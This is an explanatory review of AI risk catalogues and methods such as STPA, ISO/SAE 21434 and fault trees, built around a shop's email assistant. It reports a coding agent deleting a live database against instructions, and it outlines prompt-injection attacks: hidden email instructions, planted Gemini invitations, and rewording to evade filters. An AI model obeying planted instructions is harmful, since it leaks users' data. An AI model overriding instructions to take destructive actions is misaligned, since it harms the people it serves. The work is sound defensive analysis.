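About two-thirds of the mitigations (539) come from documents that explicitly connect mitigations to risks. However, the team assessed whole documents, and it reports that many individual mitigations do not specify a risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* describes database links from each mitigation to its source, supporting evidence and a category in the taxonomy, but not to a risk. Readers may therefore have to return to the original document to learn what a mitigation is for.

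The clearest link is in the Unified Control Framework, one of the 13 documents, which matches control 037, "implement AI alignment validation system", to the risk of an AI system pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. That risk is also one of MIT's 24 subdomains, so a reader can go from MIT's list of risks to a named control. The control's name does not specify a validation method, though, and researchers still disagree about how to validate a system's alignment.

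Saeri and colleagues call a mapping from mitigations to risks "a critical next step". They suggest building on the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues, which connects measures to risk sources. Mapping to risk sources is a better starting point than mapping to harms, because a risk source is closer to the mechanism that a control has to act on.

The taxonomy also does not assess how well any mitigation works, what it costs or how it interacts with others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes instructions for AI assistants that use its website, which tell them to keep mitigations separate from evidence about their effectiveness.

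#### The AI Risk Navigator

*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a website that brings together the Initiative's datasets, which used to be on separate pages with no easy way to move between them. The datasets are linked by 24 shared subdomain tags. A user picks a subdomain and sees risks from the literature, reported incidents and governance documents, such as laws, on one page. Michaels and colleagues call this "co-location rather than synthesis", since readers have to draw the connections themselves.

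The Navigator makes it much easier to check whether a risk that academics discuss has already hurt someone. It helps less with choosing a control. In April 2026, Michaels and colleagues were still exploring a systematic mapping between the risk and mitigation taxonomies.

Even a finished mapping to subdomains would only shorten the list the engineer has to read, because attacks that need different defences, such as jailbreaking and data extraction, share a subdomain.

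### What organisations do after an incident

The documents in MIT's collection mostly recommend or require measures. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what companies, courts and governments reportedly did after something went wrong. The study first appeared in March 2026, and the figures here come from a later revision.

It covers 9,705 entries from three collections of AI incidents: 7,027 from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. One news article represents each entry. It does not remove duplicates across the collections, so some incidents are counted two or three times.

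They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, for most of the reading:

1. The model listed the actions that each article said someone had taken in response to the incident. It found some in 6,902 articles and none in the other 2,803.
2. It grouped these actions into draft categories, working through the incidents in batches of 2,000.
3. The researchers compared the drafts with MIT's taxonomy by hand and created new categories for actions that did not match.
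4. The model gave each article up to five labels from the finished list. Formatting errors removed nine articles, which left 6,893.

#### Checking the labels

A second language model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared 375 of the extracted statements with the original articles and judged 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the others left out a qualification or the name of whoever made the claim. Such errors can make a company's promise look like something it has already done.

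Two people also labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's labels. The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = number of labels both chose ÷ number of labels at least one chose

If one person chooses "investigation" and "lawsuit" and the other chooses "investigation" and "compensation", they share one of three labels, so the index is 0.33. Across all 300 records, the two people scored 0.66 with each other, and the model scored 0.76 with one and 0.81 with the other.

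That is good agreement for a task with 32 possible labels. But the model and the people saw only the subcategory names, without the definitions or the rules for borderline cases. Their agreement therefore shows that they understood the names similarly, but it doesn't show that the labels follow the definitions.

#### The categories they added

Popchanovska and colleagues added four categories to MIT's scheme. The table gives the lowest and highest share of classified records among the three collections.

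| New category | Examples | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory & enforcement actions | Lawsuits, fines, orders from a regulator | 34–45% |
| Corrective & restrictive actions | Switching off a feature, withdrawing a service from a country | 20–25% |
| Financial, economic & market controls | Compensation, removal from an app store | 13–16% |
| Avoidance & denial | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to act | 3–4% |

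They also added two subcategories to MIT's existing categories. "Incident investigation" was the most common label overall, appearing in 30–43% of records. "Training and supportive measures", such as hiring more moderators or counselling victims, appeared in 11–17%.

Together, the additions account for 37% of the labels in the AI Incident Database, 37% in AIAAIC and 42% in the OECD monitor. These percentages overstate how much of what happens after an incident MIT's taxonomy had missed, because some of the additions overlap with it. Investigation makes up nearly a quarter of the added labels, and MIT already had subcategories for auditing and incident response. MIT's examples also include emergency shutdowns. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge these overlaps and describe some of their additions as finer divisions of MIT's categories.

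The more important additions, such as lawsuits and fines, involve people outside the organisation, whereas MIT's taxonomy covers actions that a company can plan and take itself. Fines may push companies to take more care, but an engineer can't choose a fine as a control. The researchers also include denial, which is not a mitigation, because it can delay a repair and so prolong the harm.

One of their examples combines several of these responses. In 2023, after a data breach had exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, Italy's data protection authority temporarily ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy but said it believed it was complying with the law. It restored the service after fixing several of the problems the authority had identified. The labels record the order and the withdrawal, but another company could not learn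 from them how to prevent a similar breach.

#### What news reports leave out

Courts and regulators usually act in public, but companies seldom announce that they have retrained a model, repaired software or changed how they monitor a system. The study can't show how common technical fixes are, because a company that quietly repaired its software could look the same in the news as one that did nothing.

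Articles also report promised actions alongside completed ones. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline said it would update the chatbot, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The study counts announced and completed actions alike, so its labels do not show whether the airline made the update.

The model labels a whole article, so it can also attach a response to the wrong incident. In one incident, ChatGPT generated a false claim that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. The record has a label for restricting a system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool.

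Popchanovska and colleagues say that their data does not show whether a response reduced harm or prevented a repeat. They propose following up incidents to see whether similar ones recur and how long the harm lasts. Until someone does this, the frequencies indicate what gets reported and should not be read as recommendations.

### Catalogues with several labels for each risk

MIT's coders assign each risk to a single subdomain. Other catalogues attach several labels to a risk, so an entry can record both a harm and its technical cause.

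#### AVID

The AI Vulnerability Database labels its entries for security, ethics and performance. It also assigns each entry to one of six stages in developing a system, from understanding the business problem to deployment. The labels are mainly for auditors, and the stages are mainly for developers.

Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce a report on a language model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The model's rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" depended on the country. The entry has labels for ethics, bias, fairness between groups, and deployment, but it lists no control. The deployment label is little help in choosing one, because people noticed the problem in a finished model, but its cause was probably in the training data, which developers would have to deal with much earlier.

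#### Cisco

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* combines its list of attacks with 25 types of harmful content, such as hate speech, scams and unauthorised medical advice. Pairing the two lists gives testers a practical way to connect security with harm, for example by checking whether a jailbreak makes a model produce each type of content.

The identifiers are less flexible, because each attack technique is numbered under one attacker goal even if it serves many. For instance, evading detection is listed under supply chain compromise, although according to the report it helps with nearly every other goal. Someone who looked up only the techniques under data theft would miss it.

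Cisco plans to connect each goal to controls that prevent, detect or correct an attack, but the first release doesn't do this comprehensively. It lists general measures by area, such as filtering outputs for content safety and tracking where a model came from for supply chain security. Two specialised parts give mitigations for particular threats. One covers 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, and the other covers 22 threats to the AI supply chain.

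#### NIST AI 600-1

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) is the largest single source in MIT's mitigation database, with 203 entries. Saeri and colleagues classify it as one of the seven documents that explicitly connect mitigations to risks. A company worried about a particular risk can therefore look up the actions linked to it.

Many of these actions are organisational. For example, vetting a supplier more carefully before buying a generative AI system may reduce several risks, but it does not block an attack on a system the company already uses. Pairing an action with a risk also does not specify which step between the source of the risk and the harm the action would interrupt.

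#### IBM's Risk Atlas

IBM groups risks by where they arise, such as in the training data, while a model is being used, or in its output, and has further groups for AI agents and non-technical risks. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) also introduces Risk Atlas Nexus, an open-source set of tools. It stores IBM's risks and those from MIT, NIST and OWASP in a knowledge graph, which is a database of things and the named connections between them. The graph connects risks to recommended actions and to detectors, which are programs that look for problems.

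*GAF-Guard* (2025) uses these tools and describes how they can identify relevant risks from an AI system's intended use, then suggest tests and mitigations. This is more convenient for choosing controls than reading a long list, but the suggestions are only as good as the connections in the graph. Users can add their own.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) calls IBM's framework one of the most operationally serious. This assessment is not fully independent, because Risk Atlas Nexus includes the Eticas taxonomy. The paper also points out that grouping risks by stage suits developers but makes it harder to compare them with legal requirements, since regulators organise by area of harm. A company therefore needs to label risks by stage for its engineers and by area of harm for its lawyers.

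#### AIRO and VAIR

The most precise links are in two ontologies, which are formal descriptions of concepts and their relations that software can search. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues developed the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) to describe AI systems and their risks (*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, 2026). Its companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), supplies more specific terms.

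AIRO separates a risk from its source, its consequence and its impact. A consequence is the direct outcome, and an impact is that outcome's effect on people, groups, society or the environment. A control can detect, mitigate or eliminate any of the four. These roughly match the four points where the café could step in.

The case in which the shop's model had memorised Ana's address could look like this:

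| AIRO concept | Entry for the shop | A control that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Personal data in the training emails | Remove the data and train the model again |
| Risk | The model may reveal a customer's address | Test the model for memorised addresses before release |
| Consequence | A reply to Ben contains Ana's address | Compare addresses in each reply with the recipient's record |
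| Impact | Ana loses privacy | Tell Ana and help her to change her phone number |

With entries like these, a program could find every control that acts on a source, or warn the shop that it has no control for a particular consequence. A shared tag such as "privacy" would put all four controls in the same group.

VAIR has 402 terms, including 44 types of risk source but only 20 types of control. Golpayegani and colleagues did not intend it to be complete. They tested the ontologies by describing three systems: an invented program that watches students during online exams, Uber's facial recognition for drivers, and a Spanish government system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Such a test can show that the concepts are adequate for describing a system, but not that the controls would work.

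#### The links compared

| Catalogue | Link between risk and mitigation | What the user still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| MIT's mitigation taxonomy | A list of mitigations, usually without a risk | Which risk each mitigation addresses |
| MIT's Navigator | A shared tag for risks, incidents and governance documents; no systematic mapping to mitigations | Which mitigations belong with a subdomain |
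| The incident-response study | Responses grouped by the article that reports them | Whether the response dealt with the cause |
| AVID | Shared tags that describe the problem | The control |
| Cisco's framework | Mostly a list, with mitigations for some specific threats | Which general measure suits which attack |
| NIST AI 600-1 | An explicit pairing of actions and risks, which works like a tag | Where the action would interrupt the mechanism |
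| IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus | A typed relation to a detector or an action | Whether the suggestion suits the system |
| AIRO and VAIR | A typed relation to a source, risk, consequence or impact | The specific entries, which someone has to write |

As with the links in ATLAS, none of these links shows how much a control reduces a risk.

### From a planted instruction to a control

The hidden instruction in Ben's email is a case of prompt injection, so the shop's engineer can look for that attack in several catalogues.

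In MIT's Navigator, the engineer would probably choose the subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks, where the page would provide examples and incidents. To find a control, the engineer could read through the subcategories of the mitigation taxonomy. The examples under model safety engineering include "input/output filtering systems", which would cover a filter that looks for hidden instructions in incoming emails. The engineer would find a suitable control this way, but only because they already know that filters can help against prompt injection.

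Cisco's report classifies direct prompt injection as technique AITech-1.1, under the attacker's goal of hijacking an AI system's objectives. The general measures for protecting a system in use include guardrails that detect prompt injection. Linking the risk to a mitigation this way takes fewer steps and leads to much the same control.

*Table 2* of FINOS's AI governance framework for financial companies lists prompt injection as risk AIR-SEC-010. The mitigations for this risk include another kind of control, AIR-DET-016, which keeps the original data's access rules when an AI system uses that data. If the shop applied this to customers' emails, the assistant could retrieve only the orders that Ben was allowed to see. It might still follow his hidden instruction, but it could not retrieve Ana's order.

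The filter is meant to block the instruction, while the access rules limit the damage if the filter misses it. The shop would be wise to use both, because attackers can reword an instruction until a filter fails to recognise it. A typed relation would show that the two controls do different jobs, which is easy to miss when they are listed together under "prompt injection".

The access rules would not have helped against the administrator's mistake, because in that case the rules themselves were wrong.

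### Evidence that a control works

One way to find out whether controls work is to look at what happened when systems that had them were attacked. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) tries to collect this information for AI agents. It gathers 602 candidate reports from 17 types of source and merges duplicates to produce 487 records, each with a supporting quotation from its source.

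The registry separates events that hurt someone from demonstrations that an attack is possible. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data without the user clicking anything. The email attack closely resembles the one on the furniture shop, but the registry does not count it as actual harm because nobody documented damage to a customer.

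| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Each record also has fields for the part of the system involved, how the event began, any guardrail and whether it was bypassed, and how the problem was fixed. The record therefore links the harm, the mechanism and the control through a single event. Most incident databases do not require this much technical detail.

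For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show how the controls performed. Kumar and colleagues therefore leave control outcomes out of their statistics and warn against using the registry to judge whether controls work. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, which gives it an interest in how people see these risks.

Complete records would not solve the problem, because people rarely report the attacks that a control stops. Suppose one company's guardrail stops 990 of 1,000 attacks and another's stops 500. If a registry receives reports of three successful attacks on each company, both guardrails will appear to have failed every time, although the second lets through fifty times as many attacks as the first.

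Controlled tests avoid this problem because the tester knows how many attacks there were. AgentDojo, for example, gives agents 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, and checks what the agent did. A developer can run the same cases with and without a guardrail and compare the results. The ordinary tasks show whether the guardrail also stops the agent from doing its job.

The results apply only to the kinds of failure in the test. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases. In each case, an attacker has planted an instruction in the information that a tool returns to the agent. A guardrail could stop all of these attacks and still do nothing about the 92 failures in the registry that had no attacker, including the database deletion at Replit.

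## Working back from a harm to a security control

Before testing a guardrail, someone has to decide which failures matter and how strongly to protect against them. Considering possible harms helps with both decisions. The severity of a harm can determine how much protection a system needs, and an analyst can start from a harm, work back to the mechanism that causes it, and then identify a control.

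### Severity and the level of protection

US federal agencies must rate their information systems by how much damage a security failure could do. The rules are in a standard called FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). For each type of information, an agency considers a loss of confidentiality, a loss of integrity and a loss of availability. It then rates the likely effect of each loss on its operations, its assets and individual people:

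| Level | Overall effect | Harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Deaths or life-threatening injuries |

A system takes the highest rating of any information in it, which NIST calls the "high water mark". In one NIST example, a power plant's control system holds sensor readings and routine office records. Nobody would suffer if the readings leaked, but false or missing readings could have a severe effect. The system therefore rates high for integrity and availability, even though the office records rate low for everything.

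The highest of the three ratings then determines the baseline, a ready-made set of controls. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) has one for each level. Not counting optional enhancements, the low baseline has 131 controls, the moderate 177 and the high 188. The controls come from a larger catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which covers human error and natural disasters as well as attacks. Companies can use the baselines voluntarily. The furniture shop might rate its customer records moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, which would give its email assistant the moderate baseline.

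The severity of a harm determines how much protection an organization starts with, but not which kind. NIST deliberately does not sort its controls by confidentiality, integrity and availability, because a failure in one usually affects the others. A police system rated high because a leak could get an informant killed therefore starts with the same list of controls as a hospital system rated high because an outage could kill a patient.

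An organisation then adapts the list to its own circumstances, and has to record a reason for each control it removes. For example, the shop could drop some measures that only protect availability. An organisation may also have to add controls, because the baselines do not account for malicious insiders or for advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. It cannot work out whether it faces such attackers from how bad a breach would be, so it also needs information about threats.

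Privacy is a partial exception, because this kind of harm does lead to a list of controls. NIST has a separate privacy baseline for systems that process personal data, whatever their impact level. This baseline, too, is only a starting point, and agencies adjust it after studying how their system handles the data.

Similarly, several developers of frontier AI models set thresholds for severe harm, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and commit to protecting a model's weights more strongly once it crosses one. The threshold helps the developer decide how capable a thief its security must keep out. Engineers still have to work out whether that thief would use a stolen password, a bribed employee or a flaw in a server.

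### NIST's controls for AI systems

NIST is adapting its control catalogue to AI through "overlays", which are sets of controls customised for a particular technology or use. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued a draft outline of an overlay for predictive AI, with two examples: a model that forecasts when machines will break down and one that screens job applicants. The proposed method has three steps:

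1. Assume that the system has a moderate impact level and that the organisation already uses the moderate baseline.
2. Match attacks from NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning with controls in the catalogue.
3. Adapt each control to the way the organisation uses AI.

In this method, the severity of the harm determines the general protections, and the list of attacks determines what to add for AI. One control in the overlay is "least privilege", the rule that users and programs should have only the access they need. The moderate baseline already includes it, but the overlay explains how to apply it to models and to the software that trains and runs them, and has a place to record the attack it addresses. Other candidates include filtering a model's outputs and differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits what a model can reveal about any one record.

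The assumption of moderate impact keeps the overlay simple, but it won't suit every system. An organisation whose AI system could kill someone would have to start from the high baseline and check whether the AI additions are still strong enough. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption and has asked for alternatives.

The work is behind schedule. NIST planned to publish drafts of an overview and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June. Overlays for generative AI, AI developers and AI agents were to follow, with final versions in 2027. In October 2026, the newest overlay text on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), was still the January outline. The project's name changed because an executive order of 29 September told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial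 Intelligence", but its subject is the same.

On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a new draft of its attack classification that focuses on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. The draft is probably more useful to the furniture shop than the predictive AI overlay, because the shop's assistant searches records and sends emails.

In the related *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) apply NIST's general list of security outcomes to three areas: protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The profile is meant to help an organisation decide which outcomes to work on first, while the overlays help it choose and adapt controls. The profile is still a preliminary draft. NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May 2026, and the project's page, now called *Cyber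 SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

### Starting from a loss with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that starts with the losses people want to prevent. It treats a system as a set of controllers, which may be people or programs, that give commands and receive feedback. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a system can cause a loss even when every component works properly, so an analyst using STPA does not have to assume that anything has broken.

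For the furniture shop, the analysis could go like this:

1. **Losses.** The analyst lists the outcomes to prevent. One is that a customer loses privacy.
2. **Hazards.** The analyst looks for states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Here, one hazard is that a reply to one customer contains another customer's details.
3. **Control structure.** The analyst draws who or what can give commands. Staff set permissions, the assistant queries the database, and the assistant tells the mail program to send a reply.
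4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or to stop it too soon. "Send the reply" is unsafe when the reply contains someone else's address.
5. **Constraints.** The analyst turns each danger into a rule, such as "the mail program must not send a customer's details to anyone else".

A "hazard" in STPA is a state of the whole system, which is narrower than a risk source. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the main constraints by inverting the hazards and adds "if-then" rules for what to do when the system enters a hazardous state anyway. For example, if the shop finds that a reply with the wrong address has gone out, it must tell the customer whose address it was.

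The analyst then asks why the assistant might give the unsafe command and finds three possible causes: the planted instruction, the wrong permission and the memorised data. The constraint covers all three, which suggests checking each reply just before the mail program sends it.

#### A calendar agent that reveals too much

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can read and change events and send emails. In the paper's example, which involves no attack on the system, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The user agrees to move the meeting, and the agent mentions the appointment when it emails colleagues about the change.

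The analysis starts by asking what each person affected values. The user values privacy, and the other people at the meeting value prompt notice of changes. Doshi and colleagues turn these values into losses, then into requirements and finally into rules that a program can enforce:

| Loss | Requirement | Enforceable rule |
|---|---|---|
| The user's private information leaks | Emails contain only essential details unless the user authorises more | No email may contain data that is private from its recipient |
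| Other people learn of a change too late | The agent promptly tells everyone else at the event | After each change, the agent must send one email to every attendee |

A program outside the model would check each action before the agent carries it out. It could allow the action, block it, ask the user to confirm it, or require another action. Doshi and colleagues want to reserve confirmations for ambiguous or important cases, because people who see too many requests get used to approving them.

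They prefer fixed rules to a second language model that reads outgoing emails, which might not identify the name of an appointment as sensitive. But the rules can be strict. For example, banning the agent from sending any email after it has read the calendar would protect the appointment but make it hard for the agent to tell colleagues about a clash.

Doshi and colleagues tested the rules by describing the agent in Alloy, a formal language that lets software search for sequences of events that break a rule. Without the rules, the software quickly found ways for private data to reach an outside email. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and notify people.

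This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and still allow the agent to act. But the search covered only a formal model of the agent, up to a set number of steps, and the researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The result also depends on correct labels. If the calendar marks the medical appointment "public", the rule lets it through.

Because the analysis started from a loss rather than an attack, the privacy rule covers both accidental and deliberate leaks. It would block the email whether the agent misjudged what colleagues should know or followed an instruction an attacker planted in an invitation.

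### Starting from damage with ISO/SAE 21434

Carmakers have a similar procedure for security in ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for road vehicles. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) summarises its threat analysis. A car that an attacker can make brake suddenly on a motorway illustrates the main steps:

1. **Damage scenario.** The sudden braking causes a crash. The analyst rates the damage from negligible to severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy.
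2. **Threat scenario.** Someone compromises a security property of an asset, in this case the integrity of the messages that control the brakes.
3. **Attack path.** The attacker breaks into the entertainment system through its mobile connection, gets from there to the car's internal network, and sends a false message to the brakes.
4. **Feasibility.** The analyst rates how practical the path is, from very low to high.
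5. **Risk value.** The analyst combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5.
6. **Risk treatment.** The carmaker can avoid the risk by removing the mobile connection, reduce it by separating the two networks, share it through insurance, or retain it.

The standard does not prescribe how to rate feasibility. One approach adds scores for the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack needs. A simpler one is based only on whether the attacker can work over a network, must be near the car, or must touch it.

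*Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) explains that one damage scenario can have several threat scenarios, and one threat scenario can lead to several kinds of damage. For the same reason, a harm category doesn't determine which control to use. The standard therefore requires the analyst to write down the threats and attack paths that connect the damage to the treatment. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes two ways to find these paths. An analyst can start from a threat scenario and work out how someone could carry it out, or start from known vulnerabilities and work out what they could lead to.

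When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard gives the example of using the rating of the easiest one. A carmaker that closes one of two easy paths therefore doesn't lower the threat's rating until it closes the other. This makes sense when an attacker can choose between them. The drawback is that a threat with ten easy paths gets the same rating as a threat with one.

The standard defines an attack path as a set of deliberate actions, so the definition would cover Ben's hidden instruction but not the administrator's mistake. STPA suits the shop better in this respect.

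#### Fourteen attacks on Gemini assistants

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) adapted the standard to assistants based on Google's Gemini models. They examined attacks in which someone plants instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document, then waits for the user to ask the assistant about it. They carried out the attacks on their own accounts and rated 14 outcomes.

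The impact of each outcome is its highest rating for financial, operational, safety or privacy damage. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Five of the scores resemble the factors in the car standard, and the sixth is how much the user has to do for the attack to work. A table then combines impact and likelihood into these risk ratings:

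| Risk | Outcomes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | Stealing emails, streaming video of the user, opening the windows of the user's home |
| Very high | 2 | Stealing details of meetings, phishing |
| High | 4 | Finding the user's location, switching on a boiler |
| Medium | 3 | Spam, deleting calendar events |
| Low | 1 | Disinformation |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats were high or worse, but ten of the 14 ratings they list are, which is 71%. They may have counted the video attack twice, since they demonstrated it on two versions of the assistant.

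The ratings are based on the harms, but the proposed defences target the mechanism behind them. For example, after reading outside material, the assistant could ask the user to confirm an action, or its developer could stop one part of it from passing its context to another. Either measure could help against both stolen emails and an open window.

With a combination of such measures in place, Nassi and colleagues estimated that the risks would fall to between very low and medium. They reached this result by scoring the attacks again, not by repeating them. The new scores were 1 for equipment, 1 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 0 for knowledge, 0 for preparation time and 2 for user interaction:

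likelihood = (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17

An average below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". If any one of the six scores were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, which is "moderately likely", and the outcomes with critical impact would be high risks instead of medium ones. The improvement is plausible, but the rating depends on a very small difference in judgement.

The method also rates damage to one user at a time. A worm that steals emails and sends itself to the victim's contacts gets the same rating as a single theft, although it could reach many more people. An assistant's developer would need to add a measure of scale before using these ratings to set priorities.

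Google told the researchers that it had since deployed several defences, including more confirmations for sensitive actions and better detection of planted instructions, and had validated them in internal tests.

### A fault tree for the shop's leak

The shop can use a fault tree to estimate the probability of a leak, which neither STPA nor the car standard provides. A fault tree is a diagram with an unwanted event at the top and its possible causes on the branches below. Here the top event is "the assistant sends one customer's details to another at least once in a year". Any one of the three causes is enough to produce this event, so engineers join the branches with an OR gate.

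All the probabilities in this example are invented:

- **Planted instruction:** 0.20 a year
- **Wrong permission:** 0.10 a year
- **Memorised data:** 0.02 a year

Each of these could have branches of its own. A planted instruction causes a leak only if someone sends one and the assistant follows it, so an AND gate joins the two conditions. If the chance that someone sends one is 0.5 and the chance that the assistant then follows it is 0.4, the chance of a leak by this route is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

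If the three causes are independent, the easiest way to find the chance of a leak is to work out the chance of a year without one:

chance of a leak = 1 − (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.294

The shop is considering two controls. One is an access check at the database, which releases an order only if it belongs to the customer who sent the email. It does not rely on the folder permissions, so it can also catch an administrator's mistake. Suppose it cuts the first two causes by 90%. It does nothing about memorised data.

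The other control is an output filter that checks each reply for personal details that don't belong in it. Suppose it halves the leaks from each of the three causes. Attackers may then learn to get around it, for example by telling the assistant to spell out the address in another language. The filter would then no longer stop any of the leaks caused by planted instructions.

| Control | Planted instruction | Wrong permission | Memorised data | Chance of a leak |
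|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.294 |
| Access check | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.049 |
| Output filter | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.154 |
| Output filter after attackers adapt | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.248 |

With these numbers, the access check is a much better response to "loss of privacy" than the filter. It cuts the chance of a leak by about 83%, because it nearly removes the two most likely causes. The filter covers every cause, but it cuts the chance by 48% at first and by only 16% once attackers adapt.

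The answer would be different if the causes had different probabilities. Suppose memorised data had a probability of 0.20 and planted instructions 0.02. The total probability of the harm would still be 0.294, but the access check would now reduce it to 0.210 and the filter to 0.154. Two shops could therefore face the same harm with the same overall probability and still need different controls.

The tree can also help in deciding what to buy next. Suppose the supplier can retrain the model to cut leaks of memorised data by 90%. Without the access check, retraining would lower the total only from 0.294 to 0.281, which may not be worth the cost. With the access check, it would lower the total by about a third, from 0.049 to 0.032. A ready-made list of privacy mitigations could include all three measures without showing that the value of one depends on the others.

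### How far to trust the result

#### Independence

The three causes may not be independent. A shop that rushes to deploy its assistant might set the wrong permissions and also neglect to test for planted instructions. This matters fairly little for the total. The chance of a leak would be 0.20 if the causes overlapped as much as possible, and 0.32 if no two ever occurred in the same year.

It matters more when the shop combines controls. If the access check and the filter fail independently, and attackers have not adapted, using both gives a chance of about 0.025. But the filter may also miss the leaks that get past the access check, perhaps because the same skilled attacker planned for both. The filter would then help only with memorised data, and the chance would be about 0.040. A shop that assumed independence would think the filter had halved its remaining risk, when the actual reduction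 was only about a fifth.

#### Unknown probabilities

Nobody knows the real probabilities for a particular shop, and incident counts do not provide them. Adding a control can also change the chance of an attack, so the table has two rows for the filter.

A range is often enough for a decision, though. Suppose the shop knows only that the chance of a leak from a planted instruction is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.50:

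| Chance from planted instructions | Total with no control | Total with access check | Total with output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.162 | 0.035 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 0.559 | 0.078 | 0.295 |

The access check is better at both ends of the range, even if attackers never adapt to the filter, so the shop can choose between the two without a more precise estimate of that risk. It would still need better numbers to decide whether the access check is worth its price.

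The tree also does not account for the severity of a leak. A year in which one address goes to the wrong person counts the same as a year in which an attacker copies every customer's details. The analyst could draw a separate tree for each size of leak, but would then need even more probabilities that nobody has measured.

#### Harms without a single path

A fault tree needs a top event that either happens or doesn't, and some social harms have no such event. Suppose pupils in a country slowly get worse at writing because they leave more of it to chatbots. No single chatbot answer causes the decline, and phones or school budgets may contribute to it. An analyst could pick a threshold, such as a 10% fall in test scores, but the branches below it would be little more than a list of possible influences.

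STPA can go somewhat further because its controllers can include schools, companies and regulators, and because it covers harms that occur without any failure. Researchers already use it to study how people might lose control of AI systems. But the analyst still has to define a hazardous state and identify someone who can keep the system out of it. For a gradual change in how millions of people learn, the useful measures would probably be decisions about teaching and exams rather than security controls.

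#### The analyst's time

These methods also take a lot of work. If the shop's system has 12 commands and the analyst asks four questions about each, the analyst must consider 48 cases before looking for causes. An assistant with 300 tools would have at least 1,200, without counting combinations of tools. Doshi and colleagues therefore limit their approach to agents with a narrow task, since it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything.

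Language models can do some of the listing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool that drafts an STPA analysis from a short description of a system. The tool automatically checks the draft for problems, an engineer judges the result, and the tool records who decided what. It includes lists of common losses and hazards for fields such as medicine and aviation, meant to stop the model from inventing things. This could make the work much less tedious, but an engineer reviewing a long, tidy draft may find it hard to notice a hazard that the draft omits.

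Gipiškis and colleagues recommend looking for risk sources in more than one way, such as using checklists and consulting specialists who know about past incidents. They warn that even then, nobody can be certain the list is complete. They also describe safety engineering as a cycle that continues after a product is on sale, so the shop should redraw its tree when it gives the assistant a new tool or learns of a new kind of attack.

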